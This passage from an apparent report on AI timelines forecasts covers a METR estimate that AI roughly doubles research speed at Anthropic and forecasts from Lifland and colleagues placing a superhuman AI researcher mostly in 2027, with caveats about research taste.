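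In November the project moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

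They then predicted when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. All of them now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

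METR's estimate is important evidence about data because it concerns the actual pace of progress at a company that already faces any shortages of data, checks and judgment. Those shortages have not prevented AI from speeding up research considerably. But this is a single, uncertain estimate, and METR would not be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

The estimate is weaker evidence about research taste. In the median run that matches it, AI's taste in September 2026 equals that of a median human researcher. Lifland and colleagues infer this figure from the speed-up, not from a test of how well AI chooses projects. AI could produce the same speed-up by writing code and running experiments very quickly while people decide what to try. In that case, its taste would be worse than the model implies, and the superhuman researcher would probably arrive later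 than February 2027.
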